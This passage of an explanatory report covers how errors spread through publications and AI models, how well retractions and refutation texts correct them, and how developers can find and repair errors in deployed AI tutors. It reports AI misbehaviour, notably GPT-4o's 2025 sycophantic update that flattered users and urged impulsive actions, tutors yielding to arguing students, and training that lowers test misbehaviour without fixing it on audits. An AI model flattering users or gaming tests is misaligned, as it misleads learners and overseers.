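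### A nonsense phrase and invented references

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real method, although scientists use scanning electron microscopes and bacteria have vegetative cells. In 2025, researchers at Queensland University of Technology traced the phrase to two articles from the 1950s. Software that digitised the articles had read across their columns, joining "vegetative" in one column to words about electron microscopy in the next. The phrase also appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

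The Queensland researchers then gave language models passages from the original articles to complete. Older models did not produce the nonsense phrase, but OpenAI's GPT-3 did, as did the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By then about two dozen scientific papers contained the phrase.

The phrase, like the fox terrier in the horse books, is odd enough that its repetition is a sign of copying. It shows that a scanning error can survive for decades and pass into several companies' models. How the phrase got into each paper is less clear. The earliest papers with the translation mistake predate ChatGPT, and later authors may have taken the phrase from those papers, from translation software or from a chatbot.

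Invented references are better evidence that text from models gets published. A language model asked for sources can combine plausible authors, a title and a journal into a reference to an article that doesn't exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 such references in about 50 (roughly 1%) of the more than 4,800 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Even experts in the technology had missed them, both as authors and as reviewers.

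The true share could be higher, because the company counted only the references it could confirm were invented. But some of those could be human mistakes, since an author who garbles a real title may leave a reference that appears in no database. An invented reference may also accompany a true statement, as when an author knows something true, asks a chatbot for a source and gets a fictional one. The 1% is therefore a rough measure of careless checking at one conference, not of how many papers contain a chatbot's false claims.

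### How often the loop closes

For an AI tutor's error to sustain itself, a model has to produce it, people have to publish it, and a later model has to learn it from the published text or find it there. Each step happens. Chatbots repeated bixonimania, authors published references that models had invented, and models learned a phrase that began as a scanning fault. But none of these cases traces a single error from a model into print and back into a model. They also don't show how often an ordinary error would go through all three steps, and that frequency determines whether the loop dies out or grows.

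Searching for strange words cannot supply that number, because it finds nonsense phrases but misses believable errors. Like the famous textbook errors, the cases it finds are not a random sample.

A single planted disease cannot establish the rate either, because one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any rate. Researchers could plant 100 harmless inventions on different subjects, then count how many of them chatbots repeat and how many of them authors cite. They could also start from errors that models already make. They would record a random sample of a model's false statements on the day of its release, search for the same statements in papers published before and after that date, and ask the people who wrote the later papers where they had found them. Without searching the earlier papers, they could mistake an old textbook myth for a chatbot's invention.

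## Trials of retractions, notices and refutations

*Cureus* retracted the paper that had cited bixonimania, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* added a warning to the 1980 letter on opioid addiction, but neither case shows whether such a notice works. Randomised trials can measure a correction's effect by comparing what happens with and without it. Researchers have run such trials on authors who relied on withdrawn papers and on learners with false beliefs.

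### Emails to authors who cited a retracted paper

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, typically because of error or fraud. The journal marks the paper as withdrawn, but researchers who have already cited it will not find out unless they happen to see the notice, as the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot* page explains. The institute, at the University of Oxford, built RetractoBot, software that emails these researchers.

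In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre report a trial of the RetractoBot software on 15,921 retracted articles. They randomly chose about half of the articles, and in January and February 2024 the software delivered 246,749 emails to authors who had cited them. It sent no emails about the other half. The researchers waited three months for papers already in press to appear, then counted new citations of all the articles for a year.

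The emails had no detectable effect on the citation rate. The estimate was −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.055 to 0.041. The published summary does not give the unit. If the figure is a difference in citations per article, the emails prevented at most about one citation for every 18 articles. If it is a coefficient from the statistical model, they reduced citations by at most about 5%. Either way, a large effect within the first year is very unlikely.

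The authors' prior knowledge does not explain this result. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question in the email, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions. But only about 6% of the emails got an answer, and authors who already knew may have been less likely to reply.

A better explanation may be that the emails went to people who had cited an article before, while the trial counted citations by everyone. Suppose a group of retracted articles receives 1,000 new citations in a year, 50 of them from authors who had cited the articles earlier. If the emails persuade half of those authors to stop, the total falls by only 2.5%, which this trial could easily miss. The result is therefore weak evidence that authors ignore a correction they receive, and stronger evidence that telling past users about a faulty source does little to keep new users away from it.

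DeVito and colleagues add that reference-management software increasingly flags retractions, so authors in both groups may have had some warning. The trial also did not measure whether recipients changed their minds or corrected what they had already published. The researchers plan to check citations again after 24 months.

### Authors who knew and did not act

A smaller trial did look at whether authors correct their published work. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues began with 27 retracted clinical trials by one research group and found 88 publications that had used those trials as evidence without acknowledging the retractions. Seventy were systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, and 18 were guidelines for doctors. Two researchers independently judged that removing the retracted trials would probably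 change the findings of 45 of the 88, and that 39 of those changes would be substantial.

The team excluded two publications that already carried corrections. For the other 86, it emailed the authors up to three times, randomly varying whether the emails went to one author or up to three, and whether they also went to the journal's editor. Emailing up to three authors instead of one raised the share of publications with a reply from 40% to 62%. Including the editor made no clear difference to replies, and neither approach led to more corrections.

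A year later, nine publications, about one in ten, carried a correction. The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers* (2023) lists one retraction and eight warnings, and reports that only four of the nine notices were directly linked to the publication. About 80% of the authors who replied were unsure what to do or did not intend to change anything. Some said that the publication was too old, that they had no time to redo the analysis, or that one trial would not affect the result.

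That last reason could be valid where the retracted trial carried little weight. But authors were no more likely to act when Avenell and colleagues expected the findings to change. An email was sent about every publication in the trial, so it is impossible to tell how many of the nine corrections would have appeared without one.

### Citations after an editorial notice

A journal's notice may work no better than an email. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 study in which Hugo Studd, Avenell and two colleagues examined 172 clinical-trial papers by one nutrition researcher. The team had reported concerns about all of them to the journals in 2019. The journals had since retracted 23, published expressions of concern (formal warnings that fall short of retraction) about 38, and attached other notices to 41. The other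 70 had no notice.

Citations of both flagged and unflagged papers rose until 45 to 65 months after publication, then declined at similar rates. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, close to when citations peak anyway. Anyone who looked only at the retracted papers would have seen citations fall after the notice and might have concluded that the notice caused the decline.

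Editors chose which papers to flag, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Jodi Schneider, who directs an information-quality laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called the results sobering but was not convinced that they apply more widely. Studd's team replied that the papers had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers, and that others should treat the result as general until evidence shows otherwise. The range of journals makes it unlikely that one publisher's badly displayed notices explain the result, but papers by this author, or in this field, could still be unusual. RetractoBot covered far more articles, but it tested emails about retractions rather than the retractions themselves.

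Some later citations could be critical and therefore harmless. The team did not read the thousands of citing articles, but says that in an earlier case it studied, the vast majority of continuing citations mentioned no concerns.

### Retracted trials in later evidence

Citing a retracted study matters most when an author uses its data. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, searched for every systematic review that had included any of 1,330 retracted trials in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. They found 847. Most came out before the retraction, but 324 (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they used.

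The researchers then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, and it gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. About four in five showed neither change, usually because the other studies outweighed the retracted one. Small meta-analyses were more likely to change.

A 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery pooled 19 trials and found 36% more nausea with droperidol than with granisetron. Journals later retracted 16 of those trials, and the other three show no clear difference between the drugs. The retractions also left no evidence for a result on dizziness in the same review.

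Xu and colleagues also found 157 guideline documents that drew on reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had seriously distorted. A guideline may cite a review without using the affected result, so the number that gave bad advice may be lower. For example, a 2014 guideline cited the nausea review but did not use its comparison of droperidol and granisetron. Only 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials appeared in any of these meta-analyses, so a minority of the trials caused the damage.

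Few reviews are corrected without prompting after a study they include is retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* puts the share at 5%. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, now marks those that include retracted studies and is developing automatic alerts for their authors. Authors may be easier to reach before they publish. In a planned trial, *FLoRA-Notify*, researchers will email people whose preprints cite a study that others have tried to replicate, while the text is still easy to revise.

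### People who remember the correction but use the error

People may go on using a false claim after reading a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, people read 10 to 15 short statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one retracts this. Researchers then ask them questions such as what could have caused the explosions. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction usually makes people blame the liquids less, but often still more than people who never read about them. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that this happens even when people demonstrably remember the correction.

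One explanation is that withdrawing a claim without replacing it leaves a gap in the story. The fire must have had a cause, and the liquids remain the only candidate if the correction doesn't supply another.

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, misinformation still had a small influence after it was corrected (a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation), which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The effect may depend on the subject. *Did he or didn't he?* tested withdrawn claims that damaged a person's reputation and found a small continued influence in only one of three experiments.

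Other estimates are much larger, though researchers have disputed how to calculate them for science. A 2023 meta-analysis concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were "on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this conclusion came from pooling two different effects. Corrections reduced belief in the false claims by 0.39 standard deviations, and the claims' remaining influence after correction was 0.34. The meta-analysis counted the second effect as negative and combined it with the first, giving an average of 0.11, not significantly different from zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to telling a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet had no effect.

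Chan and Albarracin (2025), in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, defend the calculation. They define debunking as getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it. They also found signs that researchers who study corrections leave their failures unpublished, while those who study persistence leave out cases where little persisted. Combining the two effects made these biases less visible. But Chan and Albarracin agree that corrections have some effect, and a teacher who wants to know how much a correction helps needs the two figures separately. At face value, a correction removes slightly more than half of a false claim's influence (0.39 out of 0.73), but this is only a rough guide because just 28% of the experiments measured both effects.

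The table also includes two older meta-analyses, *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) and *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018). All figures are in standard deviations, converted from correlations where necessary.

| Meta-analysis | False claims | Effect of the correction | Influence that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues | Various | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
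| Walter and Murphy | Invented for the experiment | 1.09 | Not estimated |
| Walter and Murphy | Already in circulation | 0.28 | Not estimated |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | Various | Not estimated | 0.10 |
| Chan and Albarracin | Science | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The gap between the second and third rows matters most for education. Corrections worked far better on claims that researchers had made up than on claims people could have heard before. Someone who read the claim about the flammable liquids five minutes ago has no stake in it and has never repeated it. An AI tutor's false account of the seasons would be just as new to a learner on the first day, but after a few years it would be more like the claims in the third row.

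Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. All of these could apply to a trusted tutor with a systematic error. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, which is a reason to have the tutor deliver them itself. These patterns come from comparing studies that may have differed in other ways too.

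### How a refutation text works

A refutation is a correction that states the false claim, says that it is false and explains what is true. Here is a short one about the seasons:

> Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. This is wrong. The Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July, when Europe has its summer. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. In June the northern half leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes the ground there more directly and the days are longer. In December it leans away, and the southern half has its summer.

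An ordinary textbook passage might contain only the last three sentences. A pupil could accept all three and still think that distance causes summer, perhaps by supposing that the tilt brings the northern half closer to the Sun. ECR Hub's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Refutation Materials for Promoting Conceptual Change* uses the seasons as its example of a misconception, and notes that such ideas can survive college physics courses.

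*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) describes several theories of why refutations help. According to one, the old idea never leaves a reader's memory, but putting it next to the correct explanation brings both to mind at once. The reader can then notice the conflict, and the correct explanation becomes more likely to come to mind later.

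Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people. Refutation texts improved learning by 0.41 standard deviations compared with other learning conditions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation did better than about 66% of the comparison group. Danielson and colleagues later analysed 76 studies, some of them unpublished, and also found a consistent advantage. In each of these studies, the comparison group read a text on the same subject that did not refute the misconception, so receiving information does not by itself explain the benefit. None of the 26 factors they examined, including topic and readers' level of education, reliably changed the result.

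Danielson and colleagues cite evidence that backfire effects, in which repeating a myth spreads it, are rare and small, although teachers sometimes worry about them. The order in which a correction presents the myth and the truth also does not seem to matter much. Some guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments with 1,046 people, in which this format and one that began with the myth were both highly effective.

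How long the benefit lasts is less certain. Danielson and colleagues describe one study in which a refutation of myths about autism worked immediately, but its effect had faded by a later test. In another study the advantage shrank but remained significant, and in a third it lasted at least six months after the lesson. Repetition may help. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple reminders made the effects of fact-checks last significantly longer.

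The meta-analysis also left out interactive teaching, including conversations with a teacher or a tutoring program. An AI tutor could fit a refutation to what a pupil has just written, which might make the refutation more effective. But unlike a printed text, the tutor could also back down when the pupil argues, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did.

### Bare notices and full explanations

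The trials measured different things, so their results are hard to compare directly. RetractoBot's researchers counted citations, and an author may cite a paper without believing it or even reading it. The refutation studies mostly measured answers to questions, and a pupil can answer correctly without having fully abandoned the old idea. Taken at face value, the trials suggest that a bare notice changes little, while an explanation that replaces the false idea does more. The campaigns against front sleeping fit this pattern, since they told parents which position to use instead.

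The studies also differed in how much attention people gave the text. Participants in a refutation study read it because a researcher asked them to, whereas an author can delete an email unopened. Someone who reads about the seasons only has to change their mind, but authors who read one of Avenell and colleagues' emails faced hours of work to redo an analysis, and a better explanation would not have removed that work.

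Evidence from studies with more similar outcomes is mixed. Walter and Murphy found a correlation of 0.55 for corrections that gave people a coherent account, compared with 0.35 for corrections in general. In *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025), a study in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, brief replies on social media had small effects, and adding a link to a fact-check hardly increased them. This is compatible with the pattern, because readers still have to follow the link to find the explanation. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether online corrections should be polite or blunt, and simple or detailed. In *You're definitely wrong, maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand found that style made very little difference, which is harder to reconcile with the pattern.

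The case for explaining errors is therefore strongest in school science, where researchers have compared refutations directly with other texts on the same subject. But most of these researchers compared a refutation with an ordinary explanation, not with a bare notice that something was wrong.

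## Finding and repairing errors in a deployed AI tutor

Someone has to notice that an AI tutor is wrong before anyone can write a refutation. Suppose the tutor teaches students that a statistically significant result has less than a 5% probability of being due to chance, as most introductory psychology textbooks on sale in 2017–18 did. Its developer has to discover the error, stop the tutor from repeating it, and decide what to do about the students who have already learned it.

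### Four ways to find an error

User reports cost the developer almost nothing, and they work well for errors that learners can see, such as a sum that doesn't add up. They work badly for errors such as a fluent but false definition of an unfamiliar term. Learners in Li's statistics experiment had only about a 15% chance of reporting a planted error. Even a much lower rate can be enough at scale. If 100,000 students read a false definition and one in a thousand complains, the developer receives 100 complaints. But students who learned an incorrect version from a textbook may also complain when the tutor gives the right one, so an expert has to read the reports. Reports also tend to miss errors caused by sycophancy, because few users will complain about an answer that agrees with them.

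Teachers who review conversations can catch errors that learners miss, as they did with LearnLM's wrong common factor. But they won't catch errors they share, and many teachers misunderstand p values. Reviewing a random sample can also miss errors on rare topics. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns statistical significance, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 30,000. Reviewers can choose conversations by topic instead, but they need to know which topics to suspect.

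A developer can also keep a bank of known myths and regularly test the tutor on all of them. Wording matters, because the chatbots that Richter and colleagues tested missed far more myths when a request took them for granted. For statistical significance, the bank might include:

- a direct question about what the term means
- a request for a one-sentence definition for a 17-year-old
- a homework answer to mark that contains the false definition
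- a student who insists that the textbook supports it
- a correct definition, to catch a tutor that rejects everything.

Each item needs many fresh conversations. An error that appears one time in ten has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 29 attempts. At 29 attempts per wording, a bank of 200 myths with five wordings each would take 29,000 conversations, too many for people to mark. A language model could mark them, but it may be too lenient, as GPT-5.2 was with its own replies. The bank also misses any myth that nobody has listed and any error in its answer key.

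A developer can find errors without an answer key by comparing the tutor with another company's model. The developer sends both models a sample of learners' questions, and a specialist checks the answers that differ. This can expose errors nobody thought to look for, but it misses any that both models share, and different models make the same errors far more often than they would by chance. For example, both may well have learned a false definition from the same textbooks.

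A developer can compare the tutor with its own previous version in the same way. Syed (2026), in *TEAS*, cites research showing that an update can change how a model explains basic concepts without any notice to schools. Syed runs an educational AI company and is proposing a standard for such products, so has a stake in this warning, but the comparison takes little work. It finds only new faults, so it would probably miss a textbook myth that was already in the previous version.

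Users, teachers and a second model could all miss the false definition of significance. The bank would probably catch it, because critics have long complained about this error. None of the four methods would catch an error that specialists also believe.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how these checks can fail together. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

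OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures and released the update.

One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users had the same weakness. If people like being agreed with, asking them which version they prefer will not reveal that a model agrees too much.

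The public noticed the problem quickly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday that free users were back on the old version and paid users would follow. The first repair came three days after the release began, and the full repair was finished about five days after it began.

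A factual error would probably take much longer to notice than the sycophancy in ChatGPT, which appeared suddenly, affected conversations on every subject and was obvious to people who knew how ChatGPT usually sounded. If a false definition has been in the model since its launch, users won't see any change.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) block a release. It had previously used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. Despite the new tests, the later GPT-5.2 still sometimes gave way to students who argued with it.

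### Changing what the model reads

The quickest repair is to change the tutor's instructions rather than the model itself. The software usually gives the model these instructions before a user's first message, and the user doesn't see them. The developer could add a sentence telling the tutor to explain that a p value is calculated by assuming there is no real effect, and never to call it the probability that chance produced the result.

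A new instruction can take effect within hours, as OpenAI's did. It can also cover reworded questions, because the model processes it together with what the student types. In the experiment by Richter and colleagues, a general instruction to correct unsupported assumptions helped models catch far more hidden myths, though not all of them. However, a tutor with such an instruction may also "correct" a student who was right. Instructions take up space in every conversation, so this method suits a few serious errors better than thousands of small ones. A change to ChatGPT's instructions also does not affect tutors that other companies have built on the same model with their own instructions.

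For a longer list of errors, the developer can use retrieval, which supplies the model with text from a trusted source when it answers a question. The developer stores the corrections in a searchable collection. When a student asks a question, the software searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Adding a correction is as quick as adding a page to the collection, but the software has to run a search and the model has to process more text for every question.

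*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared SCR, a simple retrieval system, with methods that alter the model. SCR performed best, including on reworded questions, and did not affect the model's answers to unrelated questions.

Retrieval still depends on finding the right passage. A student who asks "What does significant mean here?" has named the term to search for, but a teacher who asks for worksheets for visual learners hasn't mentioned the theory of learning styles, so the software may not fetch the page that refutes it. The collection being searched also has to be reliable. In 2024, chatbots that searched the open web found pages about bixonimania, an invented medical condition.

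### Further training

Developers can also train the model on examples of the right answer. They write questions about statistical significance and good replies to them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developers then have to test the new version before releasing it. All this takes longer than changing an instruction, but it doesn't lengthen each conversation.

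The main side effect is that a model may start getting facts wrong that it previously got right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small model on 8,000 facts it already got right and 8,000 new ones. It learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it got right before training fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Accuracy did not fall like this when the researchers left out the new facts.

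They greatly reduced the loss by making the model stay close to a frozen copy of itself from early in the training:

total penalty = error on the training answers + λ × drift from the frozen copy

The number λ sets how much the drift counts. With this extra term, accuracy on the older facts fell by only about two points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the term.

The losses came mainly from overlap between new and existing knowledge. Teaching the model that an invented city with a realistic name was in Greece made it more likely to misplace real cities, but even a million inventions labelled with random codes caused almost no forgetting. A developer repairing a tutor would train it on real terms and names, where overlap is most likely. However, correcting 20 myths is a much smaller change than adding 8,000 facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested how well models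 learn new facts, and unlearning false ones may work differently.

Evidence is mixed on whether corrections carry over to reworded questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers restricted the training to protect unrelated knowledge, the new facts carried over poorly to other wordings. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, had better results with a different restricted method, which on one model corrected 61% of wrong answers in the original wording and 56% in a new one. Using new information is harder than repeating it. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on specialised material correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled the training data, but none that required advanced reasoning. A tutor could learn to define statistical significance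 correctly and still misinterpret p = 0.03 in the next exercise.

Training on test questions can also make a test less useful for detecting a problem without removing the problem in general. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples also showed good reasoning, but training directly on such examples did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

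The researchers then tried training on examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. These examples matched the best results on the original test with about a tenth as much text as the smaller of the earlier training sets, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. The experiments concern conduct, not facts, and Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the problem is sensible for narrow faults. The false definition of significance is probably narrow enough, but giving way to students who argue is a broader fault. A tutor trained only on the arguments in the developer's test bank might learn to resist only those arguments. The developer could check for this by keeping part of the bank out of training and testing the tutor on it.

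### Editing stored facts

Researchers have tried to replace individual facts inside a model without retraining it. In a typical method, they take a sentence such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and find the word that most influences the answer, usually the last part of the name. They also find the processing stage where changing that word's internal representation changes the answer most. They then calculate which representation would lead to the new answer and alter a small set of parameters to produce that representation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that editing 500 facts took only 40 to 70 minutes on a single graphics processor, or about five to eight seconds per fact.

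Published success rates for edits used to be close to 100%, but Yang and colleagues traced much of this to unrealistic tests. One test question was whom Grete Stern had married, and the correct answer was Horacio Coppola. In the older tests, the software supplied "Horacio" even if the model had started with another name, checked whether "Coppola" came next, and ignored anything the model might have added. When models had to write the whole answer themselves, average success across six methods on one model was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the older rules. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success was about 10%.

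An edited model may also have learned only to associate two words. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they did the same when the sentence ended in "is not". Models edited with any of the nine methods tested failed on negated sentences and did much worse when asked to judge whether the new fact was true or false. A tutor repaired this way might define significance correctly but fail to reject the wrong definition in a student's homework.

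Ren and colleagues measured several of these weaknesses together. The table shows their results, as percentages, for a small model that reasons before it answers and has been given a series of corrections. ROME and AlphaEdit are editing methods.

| Method | Corrected fact | Same fact, reworded | Questions that build on the fact | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15.5 |
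| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90 | 90 | 45 | 15.5 |

Even with retrieval, the model failed on more than half of the questions that built on the corrected fact. Most editing methods did even worse on knowledge about events, which involves several linked statements. The definition of significance is also more complicated than a name or a date.

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. A model represents a word as a long list of numbers, and these representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The relative effect of an edit in any one direction is:

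R = |c| / s

Here *c* is the change the edit makes, and *s* is how much the representation normally varies in that direction. If *c* is 0.1 and *s* is 10, the edit changes the representation by 1% of its usual variation. If *s* is 0.01, the same edit is ten times the usual variation and may disrupt later steps of processing. Repeated edits can add up. Corrections were less reliable when R was larger for three of the four methods tested, but not for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues call their theory a hypothesis that others could disprove.

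Newer methods may avoid the collapse. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports a method whose success does not decline as more facts are corrected. Most of the models in these studies are also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. For now, editing is still a poor choice for a tutor that has to explain a fact, apply it and recognise when a student has it wrong.

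### Returning to an earlier version

If an update caused the fault, the developer can restore the previous model. OpenAI took about a day to do this across ChatGPT, partly because it moved users gradually to keep the service stable. Restoring the old model removes every error the update introduced, however the question is worded, but users also lose whatever the update had improved.

Going back to an older version doesn't help if that version has the same error, and every version of the tutor may have had the false definition of significance. To correct it, a developer could add an instruction on the first day, put a correct explanation in the searchable collection soon afterwards, and include the topic in the training of the next model. After each step, the developer would need to repeat the tests, including questions on neighbouring topics that the tutor used to answer correctly.

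### Reaching students who have already learned the error

None of these repairs changes what former users believe. So many people use ChatGPT for tutoring that an error in a common topic could reach many learners before even a five-day repair was complete.

A provider that keeps conversations could look for affected learners by searching for the topic and using software to pick out the wrong explanations. It could then send each of those learners a short refutation. The Khanmigo trial matched pupils' messages to their exercise logs, so linking an explanation to a particular learner is feasible.

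The software would make mistakes. Suppose a million students asked about significance and 5% got the false definition. If the software recognised 90% of the false definitions and wrongly flagged 2% of the correct ones, the provider would send messages to 45,000 students who needed them and 19,000 who didn't. A good refutation would do little harm to the students who didn't need it. The 5,000 students the software missed would get no message, and neither would anyone who used the tutor without an account or learned the definition from a classmate.

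It is unclear whether any provider has notified learners about a false lesson. In its public explanation of the GPT-4o fault, OpenAI did not mention contacting the people who had received sycophantic answers. Flattery affected so many conversations that it would have been hard to say who needed a correction, whereas a false definition is easier to search for.

It is also uncertain whether messages would work. RetractoBot's emails had no detectable effect on citations of retracted papers, but the trial was a weak test of whether recipients paid attention. Learners might pay more attention to a correction inside the tutor, because it would reach them while they were studying.

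Notifying learners of errors puts their privacy at risk, because the provider must keep conversations it could otherwise delete, linked to identifiable people, for as long as it might want to correct them. Many of those people are children, who may have revealed what they find difficult at school or written about something unrelated. OpenAI acknowledges that people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A stolen or misused archive could do more harm than a wrong definition of significance.

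A provider could reduce this loss of privacy by recording only the topic, the date and the version of the tutor, then deleting the text. That record would identify everyone who had asked about significance while the fault existed, but not which of them got the wrong answer, though most would have if the error was systematic. The provider could also send schools a general correction, which requires no record of individual conversations but relies on teachers to pass it on. The loss of privacy is easiest to justify for errors that could injure someone.

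### Legal duties

The EU AI Act probably does not require a provider to report a false lesson. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. In education, high-risk systems are those that decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating during tests.

These rules do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July moved the date for educational and other stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same date.

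Most AI tutors will fall outside the high-risk category even then. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tutoring systems that give feedback and guidance during a course. They also exclude systems that students choose to use on their own, unless these lead to a recognised qualification. A tutor becomes high-risk if it writes end-of-unit reports with grades and a teacher uses these to help decide a pupil's final mark. The draft dates from May 2026, and the final version may differ.

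The draft's examples of systems outside the category include a learning companion for neurodivergent students that caters to their "individual needs and learning styles". The phrase may only mean preferences, but a model trained on official documents will be exposed to the language of the learning styles myth there too.

*Article 73* of the Act normally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities after learning of it, ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the harms that make an incident serious: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Hunton's *European Commission Opens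 Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that draft guidance counts a significant drop in accuracy as a possible malfunction. But a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms, which do not include a student's false belief about p values.

Some cases are less clear. If a high-risk marking system used the false definition to fail students who had given the right one, some might lose a university place, and a lawyer could argue that this violated their right to education. A tutor that gave student nurses the old advice on front sleeping could contribute to a death, but Article 73 would apply only if the tutor was high-risk. Even if it wasn't, the Act's separate reporting duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models might apply.

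The Commission has also revised its guidance for teachers and school leaders on using AI, but the guidance is non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*. Until the law requires more, schools could, for example, use contracts to require suppliers to test the tutor after every update and tell the school about any serious errors they find.

### Past corrections and their counterparts

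The table matches the corrections from earlier sections with steps an AI tutor's developer could take. The last column shows how well each correction worked in its original setting and, separately, how far that result is likely to apply to tutors.

| Past correction | Counterpart for an AI tutor | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A better method made it easy to count 46 chromosomes | Check the test bank's answers against original evidence, with reviewers who don't know the expected answer | Strong that the method settled the count; untested for tutors |
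| Publishers issued new textbook editions | Release a new model, then repeat the tests for old myths | Strong that new editions alone can fail, as with statistical significance; likely to apply, since models learn from the same texts |
| Textbook authors improved the Genovese story or left it out | Correct the tutor's account of a disputed story instead of making it avoid the topic | Weak: small samples and subjective ratings |
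| Writers blamed a misplaced decimal point for the spinach myth | Trace a correction to its source before giving it to the tutor | Moderate: one carefully traced case; the same check applies directly |
| A journal added a warning to the 1980 letter on addiction | Publish a notice of the error | Weak: supportive citations were already falling |
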